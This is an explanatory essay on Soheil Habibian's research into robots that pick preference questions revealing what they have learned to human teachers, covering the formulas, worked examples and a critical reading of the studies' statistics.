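# Soheil Habibian's Research on Robots That Show Their Teachers What They Have Learned

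## Who is Soheil Habibian, and what problem does his work address?

Soheil Habibian is a robotics researcher who studies how a robot can learn what a person wants and, while learning, show that person what it has learned so far. He did this work between 2020 and 2024 as a doctoral student in roboticist Dylan Losey's lab at Virginia Tech. His work is intended for people without training in robotics, such as a factory worker who teaches a robot arm to assemble a product, or someone with a physical disability who relies on an assistive robot.

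*Here's What I've Learned* (2022), by Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, opens with an example that illustrates most of the problem. A person is teaching a robot arm to put away the dishes. The person wants the arm to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table so that they won't break if they fall. The robot has already learned from the person's earlier answers where to stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them. It shows the person two motions and asks which is better. One stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high above the table the whole way and so doesn't stack them.

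The person's answer will teach the robot a good deal about height. But the person has just watched the robot propose a motion that leaves the dishes unstacked, and reasonably but wrongly concludes that it is also unsure about stacking. Nothing in the exchange corrects this mistake, so the person may well go back and teach the robot about stacking, which it has already learned.

### How a robot learns a preference from questions

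The robot in this example chooses between motions by scoring them. Its designers give it a list of features, which are measurable properties of a motion: how high the arm carries a dish, say, or how far from the stack the dish ends up. A reward function then turns the features into a single score for how well the motion fits what the person wants. Habibian and his co-authors use the simplest common form,

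$$R(\xi, \theta) = \theta \cdot f(\xi), \qquad \|\theta\| = 1.$$

Here $\xi$ is a motion, $f(\xi)$ lists its feature values, and $\theta$ lists one weight for each feature. The dot means the robot multiplies each feature value by its weight and adds up the results. If the weight on height is negative, higher motions score worse, which is what the person with the dishes wants. The robot can measure the features but does not know the weights, so learning the person's preferences means learning $\theta$. Requiring $\theta$ to have length one does not affect how the robot ranks motions, since making every weight ten times larger would scale the scores without changing their order.

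If the person cares about something missing from the list of features, they cannot teach it to the robot through their answers.

A person can teach a robot arm by guiding it through a motion, but such demonstrations are hard to give well. The person has to coordinate several joints at once, which some people's physical limitations rule out. People also do not always want a machine to copy them. For example, they prefer autonomous cars to take fewer risks than they take in their own driving. Preference questions are easier for the person, who only has to pick the best of two or more motions the robot shows. In the experiments by Habibian and colleagues, the robot always showed two motions, and the person could also answer "I don't know".

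The robot keeps track of the answers in what roboticists call its belief: the probabilities it gives to the different preferences the person might have. After each answer it updates them by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, \theta)\, P(\theta),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $q$ the motion the person chose. In words, the robot raises the probability of those weights under which the person's choice was likely, and lowers the rest. To do this it needs a model of how people choose. The usual one treats the person as mostly but not perfectly consistent, so that the chance of picking a motion grows with the exponential of its reward:

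$$P(q \mid Q, \theta) = \frac{\exp R(q, \theta)}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} \exp R(\xi, \theta)}.$$

The following invented numbers illustrate the update for the dishes. Suppose height runs from 0 to 1, and the robot considers only two pairs of weights on height and stacking distance: $(-0.6, -0.8)$, for a person who wants the dishes low, and $(0.6, -0.8)$, for a person who wants them high. The weight on stacking distance is the same in both pairs, so the robot is sure that the person wants the dishes on the stack but unsure about height. The low motion has a height of 0.1 and a stacking distance of 0, and the high motion has a height of 0.9 and a stacking distance of 0.5.

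A person who wants the dishes low scores the low motion at −0.06 and the high one at −0.94, so they pick the low one about 71 percent of the time. A person who wants them high scores the same motions at 0.06 and 0.14, and picks the low one about 48 percent of the time. If the robot started with even odds and the person chose the low motion, the probability that this person wants the dishes low rises from 50 to about 60 percent. A real robot assigns probabilities across a continuous range of weights and needs a series of answers, but it updates those probabilities in the same way after each answer.

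Since each answer takes the person time, researchers have worked hard on choosing good questions. One popular rule, volume removal, was to choose the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that this rule can produce questions people can't answer. To learn a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, for example, a robot following the rule would halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They also proved that a question comparing identical motions satisfies the rule perfectly.

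Their replacement method, which Losey co-authored, chooses the question whose answer should teach the robot the most. The robot cannot predict the answer to such a question, but the person can give it with confidence. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still select questions this way in *Asking Smarter Questions*, though they add a sentence that tells the person which features the robot is unsure about.

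The misleading question about the dishes passes this test easily. The two motions look very different, so the person has no trouble choosing, and the choice concerns the one thing the robot has yet to learn. Questions that are easy to answer can still give a false impression, because the rule only covers information the person gives the robot.

### Why show the person what the robot has learned?

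The person also forms a view of what the robot has learned. Habibian and his co-authors call this view the human's belief and model it, like the robot's, as a set of probabilities. Their central claim is that people form this belief partly from the robot's questions. If every motion in a question stacks the dishes and only the height varies, people will guess that the robot has learned to stack them but is still unsure about the height. If both vary, they will guess that it is unsure about both.

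So a robot could pick its questions with this in mind. In the dish example, Habibian and colleagues propose keeping the low motion and replacing the other with one that carries the dishes high at first, then comes down to stack them. Both motions then stack the dishes, so the person can see that stacking is not in doubt.

The robot learns less from the new question because the second motion has to spend part of its time near the table, which makes the two motions differ less in height. If the second motion's average height is 0.6 in the invented numbers above, a choice of the low motion raises the robot's confidence from 50 to about 57 percent, rather than to 60. Habibian's method for choosing questions has to determine how much of this information a robot should give up.

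Habibian and his co-authors name two benefits of showing people what a robot has inferred from their teaching. They can judge when the robot has learned the right thing and is ready to use. They can also focus further teaching on what it still lacks, instead of going over the whole task again.

I find the case for the first benefit stronger than it may look, because the robot cannot tell on its own whether it has learned the right weights. If the person answered several questions carelessly, or their preferences have since changed, the robot can be as confident in the wrong weights as it would be in the right ones. Only the person can tell the difference, and only if they can see what the robot has learned. They could deploy the robot and watch it, but they would find mistakes only after they happen, and a few runs would show only part of what it has learned.

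The second benefit depends on more conditions than the first. The person has to interpret the robot correctly, be able to act on that interpretation, and have some way to teach the missing part. When the robot picks all the questions and the person only answers them, the person can do little to direct the teaching. The benefit is easier to see when the person also gives demonstrations and can decide what to demonstrate next.

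There is also a case against making robots communicate what they have learned. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025), a review of the laboratory's first five years of work on the subject, Losey points out that communication takes effort from the designer, who has to build it, and from the user, who has to interpret it. The laboratory found through game-theoretic analysis that this effort is not worthwhile when the possible improvement in performance is negligible or when the person struggles to understand what the robot is trying to convey. A well-chosen question reduces some of the effort, since the person has to watch the motions anyway. But the person still has to understand the question, and experiments are needed to test whether people read questions the way the argument requires.

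### Communicating through motion and through added signals

Asking questions is one of several ways a robot can show what it has learned. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. They sort attempts to close this gap into implicit and explicit communication.

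Implicit communication is what a person can infer from the robot's motions alone. In their example, a robot arm learning to assemble a chair shows one motion carrying a chair leg away from the table and another carrying it towards the table, and the person infers that the robot does not know where the leg should go. Much of this communication is unintended. Any robot that shows its behaviour while learning conveys some information about what it has learned, even if its designers cared only about learning quickly. In his work on questions, Habibian tries to make sure that this information is true.

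Explicit communication uses signals that designers add to tell people what the robot has learned, such as a picture on a screen, a squeeze against the hand or a sentence. The robot with the chair leg might highlight on a screen the two regions it has learned to reach. It must first summarize its learning in a form a person can understand at a glance, but a modern robot's learning may consist of thousands of numbers that mean nothing on their own.

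A robot can communicate through both its motion and added signals, but each has a weakness. The motion has to accomplish the robot's task while also communicating with the person, and Losey describes a trade-off between these goals. An added signal doesn't constrain the motion, but it competes for the attention of a person who is busy teaching.

### Habibian's doctoral work

Habibian was part of Losey's Collaborative Robotics Lab, in Virginia Tech's department of mechanical engineering. The lab's *Publications* page lists six papers from 2022 to 2024 that Habibian co-wrote, all with Losey, so the ideas described here belong to a group. Laura Blumenschein's group at Purdue University collaborated on some of the work on touch displays. In Virginia Tech's short video *Robots collaborating with humans* (2023), Habibian describes the aim as robots that can understand people and also "be understood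 by the human".

His 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, organizes most of this research. It begins with implicit communication, covering teams of robots whose motions show a bystander how to help and then the robot that asks questions. It then turns to explicit communication, with an inflatable touch display that wraps around a robot arm and gives people information during kinesthetic teaching, in which they physically guide the arm through a task. The last part combines touch with augmented reality, in which a headset draws images over the person's view of the room, and tests the combination in a case study.

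In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, Habibian and Losey (2022) studied how robots should divide up a job so that a person nearby wants to join in. Their robots look for a "legible" division, one that people can work out from the robots' motions, even if it is slower than the most efficient one. In an online study, 50 participants preferred the legible teams, choosing them 111 times to 39 in one of two simulated games. So did 11 people who helped two real robot arms clear tennis balls off a table. People found the teams even more attractive when the work was also divided fairly, although those who were only watching did not mind if some team members had to travel farther than others.

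Those margins probably overstate the benefit of legibility somewhat, because Habibian and Losey deliberately compared their legible teams with efficient teams that were hard to read. Legibility would add less when an efficient team already happened to be clear. The in-person participants were right more often about which ball was theirs, but they were no faster at working it out.

The robots in that study only had to communicate a fixed plan. A robot that is still learning has a harder task, because what it needs to convey changes with every answer it receives.

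After his doctorate, Habibian went to Apple, according to the Virginia Tech laboratory's *People* page. Other groups have since taken up the problem. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, call the paper on questions the closest work to their own. In their approach, the human teacher chooses the pairs of motions, and the learner makes statements to correct the teacher's outdated beliefs about what it has learned.

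## How can a robot choose questions that show what it knows?

To choose a revealing question, a robot has to predict what each question would lead the person to think. In *Here's What I've Learned*, the robot does this using a short summary of its own learning and a model of how people interpret questions. It then looks for the question that would leave the person with the most accurate view of what it has learned.

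### Summarizing what the robot has learned

The robot's belief about the weights would mean little to most people even if they could see it. Habibian and colleagues summarize it by the behaviour it would produce. The robot draws a set of weights $\theta$ from its belief $b_R$, finds the motion $\xi_\theta$ that scores best under those weights, and notes that motion's features. Over many draws, each feature has a mean and a standard deviation:

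$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_R}[f(\xi_\theta)], \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \sim b_R}[f(\xi_\theta)], \qquad z^* = (\mu, \sigma).$$

The means describe how the robot would behave on average if someone deployed it now, and the standard deviations describe how unsure it is about each feature.

In the dish example the features are stacking distance and height. Suppose the robot is certain that the dishes belong on the stack, but gives even odds to a person who wants them carried low and a person who wants them carried high. Its best motion for the first person has a height of 0.2, and for the second 0.8. Both motions stack the dishes, so stacking distance has a mean and a standard deviation of 0. Height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Listing the two means first, then the two standard deviations,

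$$z^* = (0,\ 0.5;\ 0,\ 0.3).$$

The summary leaves some things out. This robot is unsure whether to carry a dish at a height of 0.2 or 0.8 and would never carry it at 0.5, but a robot whose guesses cluster loosely around 0.5 could have the same $z^*$. The summary also omits links between features, for example that a robot would stack the dishes only when it carries them low. The method would work with a richer summary.

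### How a person interprets a question

The person cannot see $z^*$. The model treats them as weighing several possible states of the robot's learning, each written $z$, and updating the probabilities as they watch its questions. It assumes that they remember only the last $k$ questions, and that they think the robot's learning stood still during those questions. After question $i$, the human's belief is then

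$$b_H(z) \propto P(z) \prod_{\tau=i-k+1}^{i} P(Q_\tau \mid z),$$

where $P(z)$ is what the person thought beforehand.

This formula does not include the person's answers. If what the robot had learned stayed the same, the person's recent answers cannot have changed it. That is a strange assumption for a teacher to make, and it becomes stranger as $k$ grows, because the oldest questions in memory come from a time when the robot knew less.

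The robot also has to know which questions the person saw. If several people take turns teaching, each person's understanding of what the robot has learned becomes outdated while the others teach. Mirenzi and Admoni study this problem, which they call "teacher-model drift". A robot using Habibian's method with several teachers would need a separate $b_H$ for each one.

The remaining piece is the probability that a robot in state $z$ would ask question $Q$:

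$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\{-\|(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z\|^2\}.$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the motions in the question. According to this formula, people expect a robot's questions to resemble its learning, with features differing between the motions only where the robot is unsure. The most revealing question is the one that gives the true state the highest probability in the person's mind:

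$$Q^*_{\text{reveal}} = \arg\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} b_H(z^*).$$

The robot picks from a fixed list $\mathcal{Q}$, which it prepares in advance by randomly varying a starting motion and pairing up the results.

For example, suppose a person considers only two possibilities and thinks them equally likely. The first, which is true, is that the robot is unsure of height only. The second is that it is unsure of both features, with $z = (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.3)$. If we write each motion as (stacking distance, height), question A shows (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8), and question B shows (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.8).

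Question A has a mean of (0, 0.5) and a standard deviation of (0, 0.3), which matches the true state exactly. Its squared distance from "unsure of both" is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, so the question is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely under the true state as under "unsure of both". The person's belief in the truth therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Question B matches "unsure of both" exactly, so the same belief falls to 0.38. If the person remembers three questions, belief in the truth reaches 0.82 after three like A and drops to 0.18 after three like B.

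These figures depend on two choices. The first is to assume that the constant hidden in the $\propto$ sign, which makes the probabilities of all the questions on the list add up to one, is the same for both states. If most questions on the list vary both features, any particular question becomes less likely under "unsure of both", and belief in the truth is higher for both A and B.

The second is the choice of units. The formula has no setting for how strongly people react to a mismatch, so the scale of the features determines this. If the stacking distance is in metres and the designers change it to centimetres, a single question makes the simulated person practically certain.

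### Adding what the robot needs to learn

A revealing question may teach the robot little, so Habibian and colleagues combine it with the information-gain rule that Bıyık and colleagues had used to find easy questions. Information gain measures how much the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's weights:

$$I(\theta^*; q \mid Q, b_R) = H(\theta^* \mid Q, b_R) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(\theta^* \mid q, Q, b_R)\big].$$

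$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. The robot can gain at most one bit from a question with two possible answers, and it gains that much when a reliable answer rules out half of its belief.

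Question A falls far short of that. The invented weights in the dish example are −0.8 on stacking distance and either −0.6 or 0.6 on height. With these weights, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. But a person who wants the dishes low picks the lower motion only 59 percent of the time, and one who wants them high picks it 41 percent of the time, so the person's uncertainty is 0.977 bits. The robot gains the difference, 0.023 bits. The gain is small because the two motions have close scores, and under the choice model a person is nearly indifferent between such motions.

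The combined method adds the two goals together:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; I(\theta^*; q \mid Q, b_R) + \lambda \cdot b_H(z^*).$$

The designer sets $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0$, the robot asks purely informative questions, and as $\lambda$ grows, its questions become more revealing. Based on their experiments, Habibian and his co-authors recommend starting with $\lambda = 1$ and $k$ of at least 3.

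A $\lambda$ of 1 does not weight the two goals equally, because one is measured in bits and the other, revealing, is measured as a probability. That probability depends on how many states the person is choosing between. It is around one half with two candidates but could be tiny with hundreds, and the same $\lambda$ would then give far less weight to revealing. The recommendation is therefore a starting point for tuning and may not carry over to a robot with different features or a different set of candidate states.

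Bıyık and colleagues had already tried a simpler way to make questions easier to interpret, by subtracting a penalty from the information gain. The penalty favours questions in which one feature differs much more than all the others, but it doesn't account for what the robot has learned. In the dish example, a question that varied only stacking distance would receive the same penalty as one that varied only height, although the first would mislead anyone teaching the robot. Modelling the human's belief lets the robot avoid such misleading questions.

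### How much do the two goals conflict?

The paper describes informative and revealing questions as opposite ends of a spectrum. The distance between them depends on the available motions. The following table applies the formulas to four questions, using the invented weights and the same two candidate states as before.

| Question | Motions, as (stacking distance, height) | Human's belief in the true state | Information gain (bits) |
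|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) | 0.62 | 0.023 |
| B | (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.8) | 0.38 | 0.020 |
| Misleading dish question | (0, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.039 |
| Fluctuating heights | (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0 |

Question A is both more informative and less misleading than question B. The two questions have the same difference in height, but in B the higher motion also leaves the dishes far from the stack. The robot already knows that the person dislikes this, so it can partly predict the answer and learns less from it. In this case, even a robot that chose questions only for their information would choose question A.

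*Asking Smarter Questions* gives some support for this. Merker and colleagues note that when a robot is confident about some features and unsure about others, information gain alone leads it to choose motions that differ in the uncertain ones. The motions may still differ in other features, though. When their robot also tells the person which features to focus on, it assumes that the person ignores the rest. Differences in the features it already knows then don't reduce the information it expects to gain, so the rule doesn't discourage them.

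The goals conflict in the misleading dish question. Its motions differ more in height, by 0.8 instead of 0.6, but only because one of them misses the stack. The robot would gain 0.039 bits from it, against 0.023 from question A, but the person would learn nothing about which of the two states is true. With these numbers, the combined method switches to question A once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13. The conflict arises when the robot has to change something it already knows about in order to vary what it is still unsure of.

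Habibian and colleagues use two motions to show that a revealing question can be useless to the robot. One motion starts low and ends high, the other starts high and ends low, and both have the same average height. The person sees the height changing and infers that the robot is unsure about it, but their choice teaches the robot nothing.

This illustration does not fit the paper's formula very well. The formula measures only differences between the two motions, not changes within one. If the height feature is the average height, as it must be for the answer to carry no information, then both motions have the same value and the question's standard deviation is zero. That puts the question at a squared distance of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ from $z^*$, whereas question A matches $z^*$ exactly.

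In the table, the two questions are still equally informative, because both candidate states have the same uncertainty about height. They differ once the person also considers a third state, in which the robot is sure of everything and has settled on a height of 0.5. If the person starts out thinking all three states are equally likely, they give the true state a probability of 0.40 after question A and 0.37 after the fluctuating question. After three questions of one kind, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.39, and the person who watched the fluctuating motions thinks the robot has more likely than not settled on a medium height.

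So by the paper's measure, question A is the more revealing of the two, and it is also informative. A designer could fix the illustration by recording height at several points along the motion, which would give the two motions different features. The robot would then learn nothing from the answer only if it knew that the person cared equally about height at every point.

The formula can favor a question that exaggerates the robot's uncertainty. With the same three states, a question showing heights of 0.1 and 0.9, with the dishes stacked both times, matches $z^*$ less closely than question A but raises belief in the truth slightly more, to 0.41. It is more informative and moves the person further from the mistaken view that the robot has settled on a height. Exaggeration would not work with a person who mainly suspected the robot of being less sure than it is.

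This suggests the trade-off is milder than the paper's spectrum implies, at least while the robot is unsure of something it can vary freely. Some conflict remains, since robots in the paper's simulations that asked only revealing questions learned about as slowly as robots that asked random ones. A likely reason is that the revealing rule does not favor new questions. Until the robot's summary $z^*$ changes, the most revealing question stays much the same.

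The conflict may be worst near the end of learning. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation. The robot is most unsure which motion a person will pick when its current estimate of their preferences gives every option the same reward. The easiest such motions to tell apart lie at right angles to that estimate in the space of features. Once the estimate is nearly correct, those motions are also nearly at right angles to the person's true preferences, so their rewards are close to zero. The person then sees only mediocre motions and no sign of progress, even though the robot's estimate has improved.

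Dennler and colleagues solve this without modelling the human's belief. Their robot samples motions from a region that shifts towards those the person has ranked highly, groups the samples into clusters and shows one from the centre of each. The options therefore keep improving but remain easy to tell apart. The combined method uses the revealing term instead. As the robot becomes more certain, its standard deviations shrink towards zero, and the most revealing questions show motions close to the one it has learned.

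### Do the questions become purely revealing?

Habibian and his co-authors offer a proof that this shift always happens. They assume that the person's preferences never change and that they always pick the motion with the higher reward. Information gain then has diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds no more after other questions than it would have added before them. From this they conclude that the gain from each new question falls to zero. Only the term $\lambda \cdot b_H(z^*)$ then influences the choice, so the robot asks purely revealing questions.

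The weak step is the inference that diminishing returns must fall to zero. Asking the same question again becomes less useful, but the robot might always find a new question that is as good as the first. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, analysed this possibility using a model in which the person's error rate does not depend on how similar the options are. They showed that if the questioner can build options freely, the best question removes the same amount of uncertainty however many came before it. For a person who never errs, as in Habibian's proof, that amount is one bit per question.

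Perfectly consistent answers therefore make the gain vanish only because the questions come from a fixed list. A consistent person always gives the same answer to the same question, so a list of 200 two-way questions can yield at most 200 bits, and the robot must eventually run out of things to learn from it. Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume a finite set of questions in their own theorem on information gain. Habibian's robots do use such a list, but the need for one isn't stated in the proof.

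Human imperfection would lead to the same result even without a list. As the robot narrows down the weights, the remaining candidates disagree about which of two motions is better only when the two are almost equally good, and only an ideal person could reliably choose between them. In the robot's choice model, answers to such questions are nearly random, so further questions would teach the robot little.

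The conclusion therefore holds for the robots in the paper, but it does not show how soon the change comes. The proof also does not establish the other half of the pattern the paper describes, that robots ask their most informative questions first. The balance at every question, including the first, depends on $\lambda$ and on how much the available questions differ in what they reveal.

The robot treats all of a person's answers as evidence about a single set of weights, which assumes that their preferences are fixed. If the person changes their mind after the robot has become confident, it goes on asking revealing questions about preferences they no longer have. The person can see that the behaviour is wrong, which is a large part of the reason for asking such questions. But when both motions are nearly identical and both are wrong, the person can't tell the robot so by choosing one, and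 answering "I don't know" doesn't help much either. They would need another way to correct it, such as a demonstration.

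## Did people understand the robot better from its questions?

Habibian's method assumes that people take whatever varies between two motions as something the robot has yet to learn. Habibian and colleagues tested this assumption in two online surveys of 50 people each. They then tested the combined method on simulated users and on 20 people who taught a real robot arm. The people who taught the arm found the combined method's questions clearer than purely informative ones. The evidence that they also drew the right conclusions about the robot is weaker.

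### Reading a robot's uncertainty from videos

The researchers recruited participants for the first survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants watched videos of a robot arm learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. Each person saw six sets of three questions. The robot was unsure only about height in half of the sets, and about both height and the ball in the other half. After each set, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

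People could tell what the robot knew from what it didn't just by watching pairs of motions. When the robot was unsure only about height, people rated height 2.71 on average, the ball 4.67 and the bowl 4.15. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, they rated those two 2.22 and 2.17, and the bowl 3.57. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand such surveys (p < .001).

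People were less accurate about how much the robot knew. It was confident about the bowl throughout, but the bowl's rating fell by more than half a point when the robot also became uncertain about the ball. People may have let their doubts about one preference affect their view of another. The motions may also have misled them slightly, because the known features varied a little between motions. In one question, for example, one motion ends directly above the bowl and the other a little to its left.

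The survey used only revealing questions. Habibian and his co-authors reasoned that if people could not interpret these, they would hardly learn more from vaguer ones. The survey therefore shows that questions can communicate what a robot knows, but not that revealing questions do it better than others. It also supports only the general idea behind the model of how people interpret questions, because anyone who assumed that the robot was unsure about the features that varied would have ranked the preferences correctly, whether or not they followed the model's exact formula. The participants only had to watch, whereas a teacher also has to decide on an answer.

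The follow-up survey tested whether a robot should reveal its uncertainty about several preferences at once. The robot was again unsure about height and the ball. It either varied both in the same question or varied one per question. Habibian and colleagues found no significant difference in people's ratings (p = .66) and concluded that people interpreted both kinds of question equally well. They expected that varying all the preferences at once would work less well if there were more than three.

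However, their test compared the average of all the ratings, which does not measure accuracy. An accurate person would rate the bowl high and the other two low, and a better method could widen that gap without changing the average. The results are consistent with this. The overall average was about 2.7 in both conditions, but the bowl scored 1.38 points above the other two preferences when the robot varied one at a time, compared with 1.05 when it varied both. That difference could be due to chance, and the reported test does not check whether it is.

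### Simulated users

The researchers compared the combined method with its alternatives by simulating 100 users with randomly chosen preferences and having each answer 20 questions. They did this for the robot arm from the surveys and for a self-driving car, where the users' preferences covered the car's speed, distance from obstacles and position in the lane.

The table gives the results for the arm after the last question. The error is the difference between what the robot had learned and what the simulated user thought it had learned. Regret is the reward lost because the robot does what it has learned instead of what the person wants.

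| Type of question | Error in the user's picture of the robot | Regret | Users answering "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 33% |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Informative | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |

The combined method communicated about as well as purely revealing questions, and its regret was as low as that of purely informative questions. The simulated users learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones.

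The simulated users interpreted the robot's questions with the same model that the robot used to choose them, so the robot would naturally do well with these users. The error figures are therefore weak evidence about whether real people would understand the robot. They do show that, in this task, the goal of learning from people's answers is compatible with the goal of revealing what the robot has learned, since adding information gain made the questions only slightly less revealing by the model's own standard.

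The regret figures depend less on that model, but by question 20 every method had learned well. In a later study, the researchers considered a robot ready to deploy once its regret fell below 0.2, and random questions had reduced the simulated arm's regret to a tenth of that. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that informative questions mainly help the robot learn sooner.

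Habibian and colleagues also describe their questions as slightly easier to answer than informative ones. After 20 questions, however, 33 percent of users answered "I don't know" to the researchers' questions and 30 percent to informative ones, a difference small enough to be chance (p = .642). Their description may fit the earlier questions better. By the end, the questions from both methods were hard, since even a user facing two equally good motions would say "I don't know" only 46 percent of the time under the simulation's rules.

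The researchers then varied the two settings of the combined method for the arm. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on revealing, from 1 to 10 reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.33 and increased regret from 0.001 to 0.008. At 100 and 1,000, the error was no lower, and regret was as high as with random questions. A designer who cares most about people understanding the robot might therefore choose a value nearer 10 than the recommended 1, at least for a task like this one.

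The other setting, $k$, is the number of recent questions the user remembers. Users who remembered only the last question never improved their understanding of the robot. For users who remembered three or more, the final error was between 0.26 and 0.36. The reporting of this test contains mistakes. The main text lists a memory of four questions where the appendix lists five. The appendix also pairs an F value of 1.09 with p < .001, although an F value so close to 1 would be expected if memory made no difference.

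### Teaching a real robot

For the first in-person study, Habibian and colleagues recruited 10 people to teach a robot arm three tasks: stacking dishes, marking a target on a table and sorting objects onto shelves. Each person taught every task twice, once with informative questions and once with the combined method, without knowing which was which. Half started with the informative questions. The robot asked eight questions each time and physically performed both motions for each question.

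Participants then rated the questions on 7-point scales. After the robot performed the motion it had learned, they rated how well the motion matched what they wanted.

| Rating | Combined | Informative | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions were easy to answer | 5.40 | 4.12 | < .01 |
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 5.22 | 3.12 | < .01 |
| The questions focused on specific parts of the task | 4.97 | 3.72 | < .01 |
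| The learned behaviour matched my preferences | 5.92 | 5.47 | .233 |

The biggest difference is in how much people thought the questions revealed. The study did not compare these impressions with what the robot had learned, so we can't tell whether people understood the robot or only felt that they did. The researchers did find that, with the combined method, the questions moved steadily closer to the final learned motion, which confirms that the robot behaved as its designers intended.

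The researchers left another scale, on whether the robot improved, out of their analysis because people's answers were too inconsistent. They suggest that people interpreted its two statements differently. One was that the robot learned and improved, and the other was that it kept asking things it already seemed to know. The combined method may have contributed to the inconsistency, because a robot that ends by asking revealing questions both improves and asks things it already seems to know.

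Habibian and his co-authors conclude from the last row of the table that their robot learned as efficiently as the informative one. Finding no significant difference among 10 people is weak evidence for that. Dennler and colleagues tested a similar claim better in their simulations. They decided in advance how much worse their method could be without users noticing, then tested whether it stayed within that margin.

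The reported statistics for the learned behaviour imply a rough 95 percent interval from about 0.3 points worse to 1.2 points better than the informative robot, so a large loss looks unlikely. In his dissertation, Habibian makes the more modest claim that the method lets a robot balance learning against communicating, and these results support that claim better.

The statistical tests also assume too many independent observations. They appear as F(1, 78), where the second number reflects how many independent observations were used. It implies 80, but 10 people rating three tasks under two methods produce only 60 scores on each scale. Even those 60 are not independent, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. A test that compared each person's ratings under the two methods would have 9 in place of 78. Merker and colleagues, who studied 12 people, correctly report 11.

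Treating several ratings from one person as if they came from different people makes results look more certain than they are. The difference in how much the questions revealed would probably still be significant in a correct test. If each person's ratings were averaged first, it would stay significant unless the gap between the methods varied across people with a standard deviation above about 2.9 points. For ease and focus, the limit is about 1.8 points, so those results are less certain.

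### Knowing when to stop teaching

In another study, 10 new participants taught the robot to stack dishes and could declare it ready to deploy after any question. With the combined method, they did so after about six questions, although judging by its regret, the robot was usually ready after two to four. With informative questions, nobody declared it ready, and everyone answered the maximum of 12 questions.

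I think this is the most persuasive result in the paper, because it concerns what people did and the difference is so large. But it may have less to do with questions than it seems. As the combined method becomes confident, it shows motions close to the one it has learned. The informative robot keeps showing motions far from the one it has learned, so people had little reason to deploy it when they had not seen it do the job properly. When people in the earlier study saw what the informative robot had learned, they rated it 5.47 out of 7. An informative robot that occasionally performed its best motion might also have persuaded people to deploy it, but the researchers did not test one.

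The study also made it easy to decide correctly, because the robot nearly always learned the task. A person who trusted any robot that looked confident would have made a good decision. The researchers did not set up a case where the robot was confident but wrong, which is when showing people what it has learned matters most. One participant came close to creating such a case by changing their preferences several times, which left it unclear when that robot was ready.

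The researchers used regret to decide whether the robot was ready, but calculating regret requires knowing what each person truly wanted. They acknowledge that they did not have this information in the earlier study, and they do not explain how they obtained it here.

### The score for the cup

The same 10 people also did a sorting task that tested directly whether they understood the robot. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers made it impossible for the robot to learn which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After 12 questions, people rated on a 7-point scale how well the robot had learned each preference.

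With the combined method, people's ratings averaged 6.05 for the shelf and 6.60 for the position on the shelf. With informative questions, the averages were 4.50 and 4.15, near the middle of the scale, although the robot had learned both preferences.

The cup matters more than either of these. People who just had a good impression of the robot would have rated everything highly, so only a low score for the cup would show that they knew what it had failed to learn. Habibian and colleagues write that people did recognize this. But the appendix to their paper gives the cup an average of 6.75 with the combined method, compared with 4.45 with informative questions. Taken literally, a score of 6.75 means people were almost certain that the robot had learned about the cup, the one thing it couldn't learn.

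This is very likely a copying error, because the averages, standard deviations and test statistic in the row for the cup are identical to those in the row for how interpretable people found the robot. Habibian and colleagues also swapped two of the F values in the table of ratings in their 2021 preprint, but corrected the mistake for the journal. The preprint describes the cup result in the same words but has no appendix to check it against.

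The overall comparison of the two methods, which gave an F value of 5.03 across all three preferences, also contradicts the printed score. If the cup had scored 6.75, the combined method would have led by at least 1.5 points on every preference. With the printed standard deviations, F would have to be at least 11.9. The lower value makes sense if the cup's score moved in the opposite direction from the other two, as the text implies.

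People probably noticed that the robot had not learned about the cup. But without the correct numbers, readers have to rely on the paper's chart and description for the study's most important result.

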